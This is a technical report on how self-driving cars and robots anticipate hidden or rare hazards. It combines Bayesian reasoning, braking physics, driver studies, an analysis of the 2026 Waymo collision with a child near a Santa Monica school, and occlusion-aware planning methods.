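# How learned perception systems anticipate rare and unseen hazards

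## What it means to anticipate a hazard that cannot be seen

Drivers often have to act on hazards they cannot see. For example, when the car ahead brakes with no junction, traffic light or queue in view, the driver behind eases off the accelerator before finding out why. Engineers who build self-driving cars and mobile robots want their machines to do the same. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) start from this case in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* and point out that a vehicle that waits for the obstacle to come into view may have little time to respond. In the driving clips they collected, the warning sign came a median of 1.63 seconds before the hazard itself, time in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 23 metres.

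In this report, a hazard is anything that could cause a collision or other harm if the vehicle continues as planned. It is hidden until one of the vehicle's sensors observes it directly. A precursor is an observable sign, such as brake lights ahead, that a hazard may be present or about to appear. The ego vehicle is the one whose perception and planning this report discusses, and its planner chooses its path and speed. An occluder is any object that blocks its sensors' view.

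### Hidden, rare, or both

Hazards can be difficult to anticipate because they are hidden or because they are unfamiliar, two largely separate problems that discussions of self-driving safety often conflate. A child behind a parked van is hidden, but any large driving dataset contains plenty of pedestrians, so a decent detector will find her as soon as she steps into view. (A Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in roughly this situation.) A mattress lying in the lane in daylight is visible from far off, but a network trained on few examples of mattresses may not recognize it. Engineers call such a scene out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations in the training data. They use the term long tail for the many situations that are each rare but together common.

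A mattress just over the crest of a hill is hidden and rare at once.

Rare hazards and hidden hazards need different remedies. Training on more pictures of mattresses helps a detector recognize the mattress in the lane, but more pictures of children don't help it find the child behind the van, because that child isn't in the camera image. For Liu and colleagues, long-tail coverage concerns how frequent a scenario is, while the reasoning they study concerns when the system infers a hazard relative to when the hazard becomes visible. A hazard that is both rare and hidden, such as a mattress over a crest, is in one respect easier than it looks. The ego vehicle can slow down for the brake lights of the car that has just met it, which are an ordinary sight, without ever identifying the mattress.

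### What there is to go on

With no direct view, a planner has to rely on indirect evidence, and it comes in about four kinds.

Place and time are the crudest evidence of an unseen hazard. The driving-simulator study *Knowing me, knowing you* used a zebra crossing, a bus station and a playground as markers that let drivers with a good mental model of the road anticipate hazards. A playground is a reason for care at four in the afternoon but hardly one at four in the morning. This evidence is very easy to collect, since a map and a clock supply most of it. But it is the same every weekday, so a system cannot use it to tell on which afternoon a child is about to run out.

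From the position of a parked van, the ego vehicle can compute which patches of road are hidden from its sensors, how close these blind spots are to its path, and how soon somebody could step out of them. It cannot compute whether anybody is there, because an empty blind spot and an occupied one produce the same sensor readings.

Other people's behaviour can reveal some of what is hidden, since they often have a better view. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who sees another car brake sharply and may infer that a pedestrian is out of sight ahead. A driver waiting to turn left similarly suggests oncoming traffic. But the same behaviour can have several explanations. A car moving at a steady speed may have an open road ahead or be part of a stream of traffic. Braking may mean a hidden obstacle,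 a red light or, as Liu and colleagues note, ordinary car-following.

Physical traces, such as a siren behind a building, headlights sweeping across a wall, or a shadow moving out from behind a parked lorry, come from the hazard itself. They are less likely than another driver's braking to have a harmless explanation. But they are faint, and many vehicles have no sensor or software that can detect them.

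### From a hint to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine such evidence, and it is easiest to use in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the hazard is present divided by the probability that it is absent, both judged before the new observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hazard is present divided by its probability if the hazard is absent. Place, time and layout mostly determine the prior odds, while behaviour and physical traces mostly affect the likelihood ratio.

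This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van on an ordinary street are 1 to 1,000. The driver ahead, who can see behind the van, brakes half the time if a pedestrian is there and one time in a hundred if nobody is. The likelihood ratio for braking is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If the driver brakes, the posterior odds are therefore 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20, which is a probability of 1/21, a little under 5%.

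Changing the circumstances changes the answer a good deal, as these variations on the same invented case show.

| Circumstances | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street, car ahead brakes for no visible reason | 1 to 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Same street, but the light ahead has just turned red | 1 to 1,000 | about 1.1 | 0.11% |
| School letting out, car ahead brakes for no visible reason | 1 to 100 | 50 | 33% |
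| Ordinary street, car ahead passes the van without braking | 1 to 1,000 | about 0.5 | 0.05% |

Nearly every driver brakes at the red light whether or not there is a pedestrian, so braking there provides almost no information. The strength of the evidence depends on what else could explain the braking, which is why a rule such as "slow down when the car ahead brakes" is a poor substitute for the inference. The last row shows that a car that does not brake is also mild evidence against a pedestrian being there. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent given the presence or absence of the pedestrian. Two cars braking in a line do not give a ratio of 2,500, because the second driver may only be reacting to the first.

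Itkina and colleagues observe that robotic systems commonly treat unseen space as either free or occupied, which leads to either dangerous or overly cautious behaviour. Both assumptions fix the probability that the space is occupied at 0 or 1, so no amount of braking by vehicles ahead can change it.

### Why 5% can be enough

If there is a 5% chance that the van hides a pedestrian, slowing down will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. It can still be the right choice, because hitting a pedestrian is so much worse than slowing down unnecessarily.

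To continue with invented figures, suppose that slowing for the van causes a three-second delay, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and that hitting a pedestrian counts as 100,000 units. Suppose also that a pedestrian who is there has a 1 in 100 chance of stepping out at the wrong moment, and that slowing prevents four out of five of the collisions that would result.

- Carrying on at 4.8% has an expected cost of 0.048 × 0.01 × 100,000, or about 48 units.
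- Slowing has an expected cost of 1 unit for the delay plus a fifth of 48 for the collisions it fails to prevent, or about 10.5 units.

Once the car ahead brakes, slowing is clearly the better choice. Before that, when the probability was about 0.1%, carrying on was slightly better, with an expected loss of 1 unit compared with 1.2 for slowing. The two choices are equally good at a probability of one in 800.

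However, the penalty assigned to hitting the pedestrian is far too low. A hundred thousand units equals about 83 hours of delay, and striking a person is much worse than that. With a more realistic penalty, the break-even point drops far below one in 1,000, and it becomes worthwhile to slow down at every parked van. Careful drivers do something like this on narrow streets, but a vehicle that did it everywhere, and braked hard each time, would obstruct traffic and risk being hit from behind. A planner therefore usually has to decide how much to slow, which requires some mechanics.

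### How slow is slow enough

A vehicle can stop in time for something that appears in its path if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second, t is the delay in seconds between the hazard coming into view and the brakes starting to slow the vehicle, a is the braking deceleration in metres per second squared, and d is the distance in metres from the front of the vehicle to the point where the hidden person could enter its path. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance.

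Take t = 0.5 s and a = 8 m/s², which is fast reaction and hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) | 4.2 m | 4.3 m | 8.5 m |
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 6.9 m | 12.1 m | 19.0 m |

If a pedestrian steps out from behind the van when the car is 12 metres away, the car can stop from 30 km/h with three and a half metres to spare. At 50 km/h, it travels nearly seven metres before the brakes take hold and reaches the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. The highest speed that satisfies the condition at 12 metres is 37.5 km/h. On a wet road, where a is 4 m/s², the car would need 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

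Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a modest reduction in speed made early does more than a violent one made late. Applied literally, however, the condition would require the car to stop as it draws level with the van, because d shrinks towards zero. A usable planner therefore also needs an assumed limit on how fast a hidden person can move, and that limit largely determines how cautious the vehicle will be.

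### How well people do it

Humans are the usual standard of comparison, and they have to learn this skill. In *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age*, Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003) tracked where 72 drivers looked in a simulator built around a real car. The drivers were 24 novices aged 16 or 17 in their first six months of driving, 24 people aged 19 to 29 and 24 aged 60 to 75. Each drove through 16 risky scenes. In one, a truck parked just before a pedestrian crossing hid anyone who might be about to cross, and the researchers recorded whether the driver looked toward the truck's front edge, where a pedestrian would emerge. No pedestrian ever emerged, because the researchers worried that real emergencies would put the drivers on guard for the rest of the session.

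Across seven measures in six of the scenes, novices behaved as if they had recognised the risk 26% of the time, compared with 40% for the younger experienced drivers and 70% for the older drivers.

| What the driver had to look at | Novices | Aged 19–29 | Aged 60–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible pedestrian near a right-turning car | 42.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |
| The area hidden by a truck waiting to turn left | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
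| The area hidden by an oncoming truck | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
| The crossing hidden by a parked truck | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |

Novices looked at the visible pedestrian nearly as often as the 19-to-29-year-olds did, but only a third as often at the parked truck. This fits an earlier finding, cited in *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness*, that experience helps more when a hazard is obscured but predictable. A plausible reason, offered in *Self-explaining roads*, is that novices have had less time to learn the statistical regularities of road scenes, which would give them worse priors in the odds calculation.

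The groups were small, and the gap between novices and younger experienced drivers was statistically significant only across all seven measures together, not on any of these four alone. Age also varies with experience. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the oldest group looked harder partly to make up for declining eyesight and reactions, so their 57% probably doesn't reflect practice alone. In *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, Wu, Sun and Gu (2021) cut video clips to black just before a hazard unfolded and asked drivers what it was, where it was and what would happen next. The 54 novices averaged 3.44 points out of 6 and the 47 experienced drivers 4.65. The effect of experience remained significant after adjusting for age, sex and schooling, but the reported effect size fell from 0.453 to 0.092.

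Looking is only part of the skill. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many studies find that novices spot a hazard about as early as experienced drivers, while others find that novices take longer to respond after spotting it. Exposure alone seems to teach little. Pradhan and colleagues mention a computer-based course in risk awareness after which 30% of young drivers braked in the scene with the left-turning truck, compared with none of the untrained drivers. They conclude that training has to make drivers actively predict the risk.

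### Why recordings of good driving teach it badly

Experienced drivers can anticipate hazards they cannot see, so an obvious way to give a machine this skill is to copy them. In imitation learning, engineers record a driver, then train a network to produce the driver's actions from the same sensor input. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a well-known limit of this method. Training reduces error only in the situations the demonstrator encountered, but when the network drives by itself, its small errors lead it into new ones.

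Demonstrators seldom encounter hidden people. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such encounters in 33,648 short recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of real traffic. They sent a simulated car along each recorded route and replayed the other road users' movements. Only three conflicts met their criteria for a vehicle test. More would presumably meet a looser definition, but it would have to be much looser for such encounters to count as common.

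If scarcity were the only problem, more recording might solve it. The harder problem is that ordinary recordings don't show why a driver should slow down. Usually the driver passes the van at normal speed and nobody emerges, so a network can only learn that passing at normal speed is fine. Sometimes the driver slows and nobody emerges. That recording shows the right action but not the reason for it, so the network can't easily distinguish it from a recording of a driver looking for a parking space.

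*MORE* (2026) reports two failures in which a learned planner's paths went 9.9 to 11.7 metres forward, while the recorded driver stayed within 0.85 metres of the starting point. In one of them, a school bus blocked the view of the road and of possible cross traffic. Two hand-picked failures are weak evidence, but a larger test points the same way. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) inserted a parked vehicle with a pedestrian behind it into real street scenes, and scored how much driving models slowed before the pedestrian came into view. Two models that turn camera images and text into driving actions scored 0.100 and 0.297 out of 1. According to the paper, low scores were to be expected because the original recordings contain no such scenes.

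*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes the problem of the missing reason with a driving example. The deceleration of the car in front affects the situation but is not among the imitator's inputs. Copying how often the demonstrator accelerates then produces a policy that accelerates at random, with probability 0.5. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of that probability more precise.

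Training a camera-based network to imitate an all-knowing demonstrator, such as a simulated driver with access to every car's position, can give the network contradictory answers for what are effectively the same images. In *Pictura* (2026), such a driver accelerated at blind corners when no car was coming and behaved differently when one was, although the camera view gave no hint of which was the case. A network that learned from cameras alone was equally cautious in both cases.

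Raw recordings can still help a planner anticipate hidden hazards. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (Jia, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared planners by time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present course and speed. The minimum time to collision in each scene averaged 3.59 seconds for a planner that ignored hidden areas, 4.91 seconds with a risk model trained on raw recordings, and 7.72 seconds when the training data also included artificial encounters with hidden vehicles. The exact margins warrant some caution because the comparison covered 100 scenes and let each planner set only its speed along a fixed path.

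Adding hidden pedestrians to the training data can teach a model to brake more or less regardless of whether anyone emerges. Luo and colleagues paired every scene in which a pedestrian emerged with a control scene that had the same parked vehicle and no pedestrian. When they left the controls out, one model's share of collision-free plans rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but its score for forward progress in scenes where nobody emerged fell from 0.669 to 0.224.

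## A Waymo robotaxi strikes a child near a school

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from between two stopped cars. She reported minor injuries. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard. The argument since then has been about whether a car passing a school at drop-off time should already have been going more slowly.

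### The collision on 24th Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the best public account in its preliminary page on the case (HWY26FH008), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The page draws on video from a school surveillance camera and from the car itself.

The robotaxi was empty. It had just dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of the school, and had turned left onto 24th Street, heading north. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the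 kerb on the far side.

The robotaxi was coming from the junction, so it reached the head of the queue first, and the Suburban was between it and the gap. The girl came from the robotaxi's left and was struck by its right-hand corner, so she had already crossed most of the car's width.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation, PE26001, five days after the crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it wrote that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB later reported that she crossed between two vehicles in a queue. In both accounts, a tall vehicle was in the way, and there may well have been double-parked cars nearby too, as NHTSA reported. The queue matters for anticipation because parents waiting in line outside a school often let their children out before they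 reach the front.

Some press reports also got the speed limit wrong. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026) said that the limit at the spot was 15 mph and that the robotaxi was therefore speeding. The NTSB's later account puts the crash about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, so the robotaxi's speed of 17 mph was legal there.

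It is less clear whether the car broke the limit just before that. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, thought it probably had, but the NTSB gives only one speed and does not state how fast the car was going when it left the slower zone. If reacting and braking took up about 7 of the 12 metres, the car had 5 metres to speed up from 15 to 17 mph. That takes an acceleration of about 1.3 m/s², which is ordinary for a car pulling away after a turn. So the car may have obeyed both limits or slightly exceeded the first. Newton also says the NTSB concluded that the robotaxi did not behave recklessly, but the agency's preliminary account contains no such conclusion.

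### What the car had to go on

The girl was hidden until she reached the edge of the Suburban, but there were plenty of signs that a child might be about to appear:

- The car was in a school zone and had stopped outside the school moments earlier.
- It was about 8:30 on a Friday, during normal drop-off hours.
- Other children and a crossing guard were in the area, according to NHTSA, along with several double-parked vehicles.
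- A line of stopped vehicles ran alongside the car's path, with gaps that the car could not see into.

Nearly all of this evidence raised the prior odds of a hidden child for the whole street, and the natural response is to drive the whole street more slowly. None of it pointed to one particular gap. The girl's door was on the side away from the robotaxi, so even its opening would have been hard to see. Neither agency mentions a vehicle ahead of the robotaxi that braked for her, which would have been the most specific clue.

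### Fast braking and the 14 mph claim

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB confirms the initial speed but gives no impact speed, so that figure comes only from Waymo. If it is right, braking removed at least seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed.

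Using what it called a "peer-reviewed model", Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at that speed as at 6 mph. If the estimate is right, the robotaxi's quick braking was a real benefit to her.

Waymo did not name the model. It is probably NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict and serves as a benchmark in Waymo's safety tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes these tests. Waymo puts its software through simulated emergencies that begin when another road user does something surprising, and requires the software to do at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar scenarios.

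NIEON has two main parts, one for when the modelled driver responds and one for what the driver does. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic often has no clear moment at which to start timing a reaction, so the underlying method starts timing when surprising evidence of a conflict first appears. The driver then responds as that evidence builds up. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the driver brakes with constant jerk, meaning that the deceleration rises at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum. Waymo simulates braking alone, a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right, and keeps whichever turns out best.

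This is a demanding standard for reactions. Kusano and colleagues point out that nobody keeps their eyes on the road all the time, and that a real driver has to choose which way to swerve without knowing which will work. They report that in reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the modelled driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when responding to another road user's mistake. They also acknowledge that parts of the model, and its application to some scenarios, depend on expert judgment.

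The modelled human very likely approaches the girl at 17 mph, as the robotaxi did. Waymo's statement refers to "this same situation", and neither part of NIEON covers the choice of speed before a conflict begins. This is unconfirmed, because Waymo has not published the calculation and its statement gives no approach speed for the human.

The numbers are also consistent with it. Suppose both drivers started at 17 mph and braked at a constant 8 m/s². Slowing to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres, so the human began braking 2 metres later, which is about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. The gap would be smaller if the human's braking built up gradually, as it does in NIEON.

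### The objection from context

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo made the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he argues that models like NIEON measure only whether a vehicle avoids a crash once it can see the person at risk, not whether it was cautious enough beforehand. He writes that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risks of a school drop-off, where a child appearing from between vehicles is not unusual.

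He also told Axios, in *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. This fits the simulator study by Pradhan and colleagues, in which the oldest drivers were the most likely to look where a hidden pedestrian might emerge.

Expecting a conflict can also change how people respond to it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) drew on a simulator experiment in which 52 people each faced three emergencies at junctions. It used only each person's first response, because reaction times and collision rates changed significantly with repetition, a sign that people had begun to anticipate the conflict. Using first responses makes sense for modelling surprised drivers, but a parent who drives past the school every morning is more like a participant facing the third emergency than the first.

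In Waymo's defence, police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*). This bears on who was at fault, but it does little to answer Koopman, since drivers slow down near schools because children may cross in the wrong place. A better defence is that Waymo does not rely on NIEON alone. Kusano and colleagues describe their tests as one of many methods for judging whether the system is ready, and limit them to responses to other people's surprising actions. Waymo may well test its choice of speed near schools in some other way. If so, it should have included that evidence in its statement on the crash, but it did not.

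The car was also going 8 mph below the limit. It may have been deliberately cautious or just speeding up after its turn. Koopman sees no reason to credit Waymo with more than it has claimed. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video would also show whether the car was holding its speed or accelerating.

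### How much slower would have been enough

The published speeds allow a rough answer. Under constant braking, a car that slows from speed v to speed u over a distance s obeys

v² − u² = 2as

where a is the deceleration. The robotaxi went from 17 mph to about 6 mph, so over the distance it had, its brakes could remove 17² − 6² = 253 from the square of its speed. A car stops within that distance if the square of its approach speed is no more than 253. The highest such speed is √253, or about 15.9 mph.

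If the robotaxi had been going about 1 mph slower, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. The same calculation gives the outcome for other approach speeds.

| Approach speed | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 19.3 mph |
| 20 mph | 12.1 mph |
| 17 mph (actual) | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 1.7 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops with about a tenth of the distance to spare |

This calculation assumes constant braking and the same distance between the car and the girl when she emerged. It also ignores the delay before the brakes took hold and treats her as standing still. Including a half-second delay, with braking at 8 m/s², raises the threshold from 15.9 to 16.3 mph, because a slower car covers less ground before its brakes act. Accounting for the girl's movement would probably raise it further, because she had nearly cleared the front of the car and a slower car would have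 given her more time. The threshold would also be slightly higher if the impact speed was well under 6 mph.

The same method can be applied to Waymo's modelled human driver, who starts braking about a quarter of a second after the robotaxi. That driver could have stopped before reaching the child if travelling at roughly 12 to 14 mph, depending on the robotaxi's own delay. Driving 3 to 5 mph slower than the robotaxi would therefore have made up for its entire advantage in reaction time. This supports Koopman's objection, although it can't show how many human drivers would have been going that slowly.

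The 15.9 mph figure depends on where the girl happened to step out, which no planner could have known, so it is not a general safe speed for that street. With the half-second delay, a car at 17 mph hits anyone who steps out and stops in its path less than 7.4 metres ahead. That distance falls only modestly at 15 mph, to 6.2 metres, but at 10 mph it falls to 3.5 metres. Passing a 30-metre queue at 10 mph instead of 17 takes almost three seconds longer. That seems little time to lose outside a school at drop-off time, particularly for a car with nobody in it.

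### Waymo's record with pedestrians

One collision is little evidence of how safe the cars are overall. On its safety-data page, Waymo estimates that its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians in 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, which makes Waymo's figure 93% lower.

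Waymo produced these figures itself, but it counts crashes from reports it must file with NHTSA and publishes the list so others can check it. The human benchmark comes from police records, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 63 rather than 93, and Waymo's figure would still be 89% lower. Experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) caution that the existing data reflect limited operating conditions.

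An independent review of individual crashes, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), is also broadly favourable. It covers 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The Santa Monica collision was the only one in which a moving Waymo ran into a person or vehicle and could plausibly bear some responsibility. Most of Waymo's other possible mistakes involved too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place, and six of the rear-end crashes happened while a Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Slowing down therefore has its own risks, although a car that passes a queue at 10 mph is much less likely to surprise the driver behind than one that stops abruptly.

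The totals can't show whether the cars anticipate hidden children. A car could have an excellent pedestrian safety record because it monitors the road constantly and brakes a quarter of a second sooner than a person, even if it does little to prepare for pedestrians it can't see.

### What the investigators have yet to answer

NHTSA opened PE26001 to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison does not address that question. The investigation also covers how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. An estimated 3,067 vehicles used the same generation of the system.

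The agency has since asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, how they detect children and groups of children, and what decisions led to the collision. It also asked for video starting 30 seconds before contact. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

Neither investigation appears to have closed. In its preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, the NTSB said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation and gave no probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a later report on a separate inquiry, mentions the January investigation but gives no outcome.

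## Planning for every road user who could be hidden

A planner can prepare for a hidden child without estimating whether one is there. It assumes that someone is at the edge of every blind spot and calculates everywhere that person could go in the next few seconds. The positions a road user could occupy at a given moment, under stated limits on speed and acceleration, are called the reachable set. The planner then chooses a path and speed that keep the vehicle clear of all these positions or let it stop before reaching them. The method needs no training data, so it doesn't depend on anyone having recorded a similar scene.

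Before the Santa Monica crash, robotaxis had already hit other road users that they could not have seen sooner. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three such Waymo collisions at junctions. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a car in one collision and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a vehicle that was turning left. A reachable-set planner could have planned for a possible hidden road user each time, because it needs to see only the occluder.

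### From a laser scan to a safe path

Firoozi, Mir and colleagues (2022), in *Occlusion-Aware MPC for Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation with Unseen Dynamic Obstacles*, describe a version simple enough to follow in full. It runs on a small wheeled robot with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Ten times a second, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It compares the distances measured by neighbouring laser beams. If one beam hits a wall 2 metres away and the next travels 6 metres, there is a blind spot behind the wall's corner, and the line of sight past the corner marks its edge.
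2. It assumes that a person could be anywhere along that edge. This is the worst case, since anyone deeper in the blind spot would take longer to come out.
3. It lets this imagined person move in any direction at up to an assumed top speed. The reachable set is a capsule (a rectangle with rounded ends) that grows with each time step. At 0.5 m/s, it grows by 5 centimetres every tenth of a second.
4. It plans ten steps ahead, looking for the fastest route to its goal that avoids the capsule at each moment. The plan must end with the robot at rest.
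5. It carries out only the first step, then scans again and makes a new plan.

Requiring every plan to end in a stop makes a safety guarantee possible. Suppose the robot carries out the first step of a safe plan but, after its next scan, can't find a new one. It can still follow the rest of the old plan and stay stopped, because that plan already allowed for every move a hidden person could make. In normal operation the robot rarely reaches the stop, because it keeps replacing the old plan with a new one.

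Firoozi and colleagues tried this in simulation and on a TurtleBot, a small research robot, which drove round a corner, a square obstacle and a triangular one. An ordinary planner cut close to the corners. The new planner took wider turns, which kept the robot away from the blind spots and let it see into them sooner. In simulation, the robot kept further away as the assumed speed of the hidden person rose from 0.3 to 0.7 m/s. Planning took 0.037 seconds on average and never more than 0.061, fast enough for ten plans a second. However, the robot tests compared only the shapes of the paths and did not count collisions. The mathematical model also let the robot change speed instantly, which a car can't do.

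### Driving past a parked van

For a car, braking has to be part of the calculation. Suppose a van is parked at the kerb and a child may be standing just in front of it, out of sight. Let w be the sideways gap in metres between the van and the path of the approaching car, and u the assumed top speed of the child in metres per second. The child needs at least w/u seconds to get into the car's path. The car, travelling at speed v, needs t + v/a seconds to stop, where t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is the deceleration. It can therefore pass the van at a steady speed if

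t + v/a ≤ w/u

This condition only requires the car to be able to stop before the child can reach its path. The car does not have to halt as it draws level with the van, as it would under the stopping condition based on distance.

The table uses the same half-second delay and 8 m/s² of braking as before. The pedestrian speeds of 1.27 and 2.80 m/s, roughly a walk and a run, come from the hidden-pedestrian tests by Luo and colleagues.

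| Gap between van and car's path | Top passing speed if people walk | Top passing speed if people run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 8 km/h | Cannot pass at any speed |
| 1.5 m | 20 km/h | 1 km/h |
| 2 m | 31 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 3 m | 54 km/h | 16 km/h |

The car may approach faster than this, provided it can slow down in time. A car approaching at 30 km/h needs 8.5 metres and 1.54 seconds to stop. In that time a running child could cover 4.3 metres, which is enough to cross the 2-metre gap diagonally and end up 3.8 metres up the road towards the car. So the car has to start braking when its front is 12.3 metres short of the van's front corner, and it should be down to about 6 km/h when it reaches that corner. It can speed up again once its sensors have a view of the space in front of the van.

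With the walking limit, a car at 30 km/h would not have to slow down, so the engineers' choice of u matters more here than anything the car can measure.

### Remembering which space was empty

The TurtleBot computes its capsules from only the latest scan, so it treats every blind spot as occupied, even one that a scan showed to be empty a moment earlier. This is a serious handicap on a road, where moving traffic keeps hiding lanes that were clear a second ago.

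Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Foresee the Unseen*, give the planner a memory. Their method relies on the fact that space just seen to be empty can fill up only as fast as road users can move into it. The planner keeps a record of every place where somebody could be hidden and updates it with each scan:

new hidden set = everywhere reachable from the old hidden set − everything now in view

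*Share the Unseen* (Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same team, gives the details. The hidden set starts as everything outside the vehicle's view. Hidden vehicles can move forwards and sideways within their lane but not backwards, while pedestrians can move in any direction at a lower speed. The simulations allow for some speeding by setting the top speed of hidden vehicles at 120% of the limit.

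Suppose a passing lorry hides 40 metres of a previously empty oncoming lane on a road with a 50 km/h limit. A hidden vehicle could be travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s. After one second it could be anywhere in the farthest 17 metres, but the 23 metres nearest the junction must still be clear. A planner without memory would immediately treat all 40 metres as occupied.

In the 2022 paper, memory significantly cut the time needed to cross several simulated junctions. For the 2024 paper, the team simulated a left turn in which a building and a passing vehicle blocked the view. They compared planners with and without memory, and tested each with and without a roadside sensor that sent the car its view of the junction after a delay. Without memory, the car came to a complete stop even with the sensor, because the passing vehicle hid the same stretch of lane from both the car and the sensor. With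 memory alone, the car slowed down for the building but did not stop. With both memory and the sensor, it kept its target speed. This is a single scenario, but it shows why a roadside sensor may be of little use to a planner without memory.

Most tests of these planners use simulators or small robots. Nyberg and colleagues also ran theirs on full-size lorries at the test track of Scania, a Swedish truck maker. A tractor unit with a semitrailer had to turn right at a T-junction, and its size forced it to swing into the opposing lane. A passing construction truck hid part of that lane from both the turning lorry and a parked lorry that was sending it messages about its own view. The system correctly inferred that the lane behind the construction truck was still empty, and it kept working when several messages were lost. So the memory works with real sensors and an unreliable radio link. The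 trial provided no figures on time saved or collisions avoided, and because no vehicle was hidden in the lane, it did not test whether the system would miss one.

### Treating the hidden driver as an opponent

Even a planner with memory has to avoid a great deal of road when its plan is long. Overtaking a truck on a two-way road might require a plan 7.5 seconds long, and in that time an unseen oncoming car at 20 m/s covers 150 metres. A planner that must stay out of all 150 metres will hardly ever pull out. Human drivers can overtake because they don't have to decide everything in advance. They drop back for a better view, edge out, and pull in again if something is coming.

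In *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, Zhang and Fisac (2021) model planning as a game between the car and a hidden opponent who knows exactly where the car is and wants to hit it. A plan that is safe against this opponent is also safe against any other driver with the same limits on speed and acceleration, including real drivers, who are not trying to hit the car.

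While the opponent is out of sight, the car has to commit to a path without knowing where the opponent is. Once the opponent comes into view, the car can respond to each move. The method depends on two sets of positions:

- The forward hidden set contains everywhere the opponent could have got to by a given moment without coming into the car's view.
- The danger zone contains every position from which the opponent could force a collision even if the car could see it and responded perfectly.

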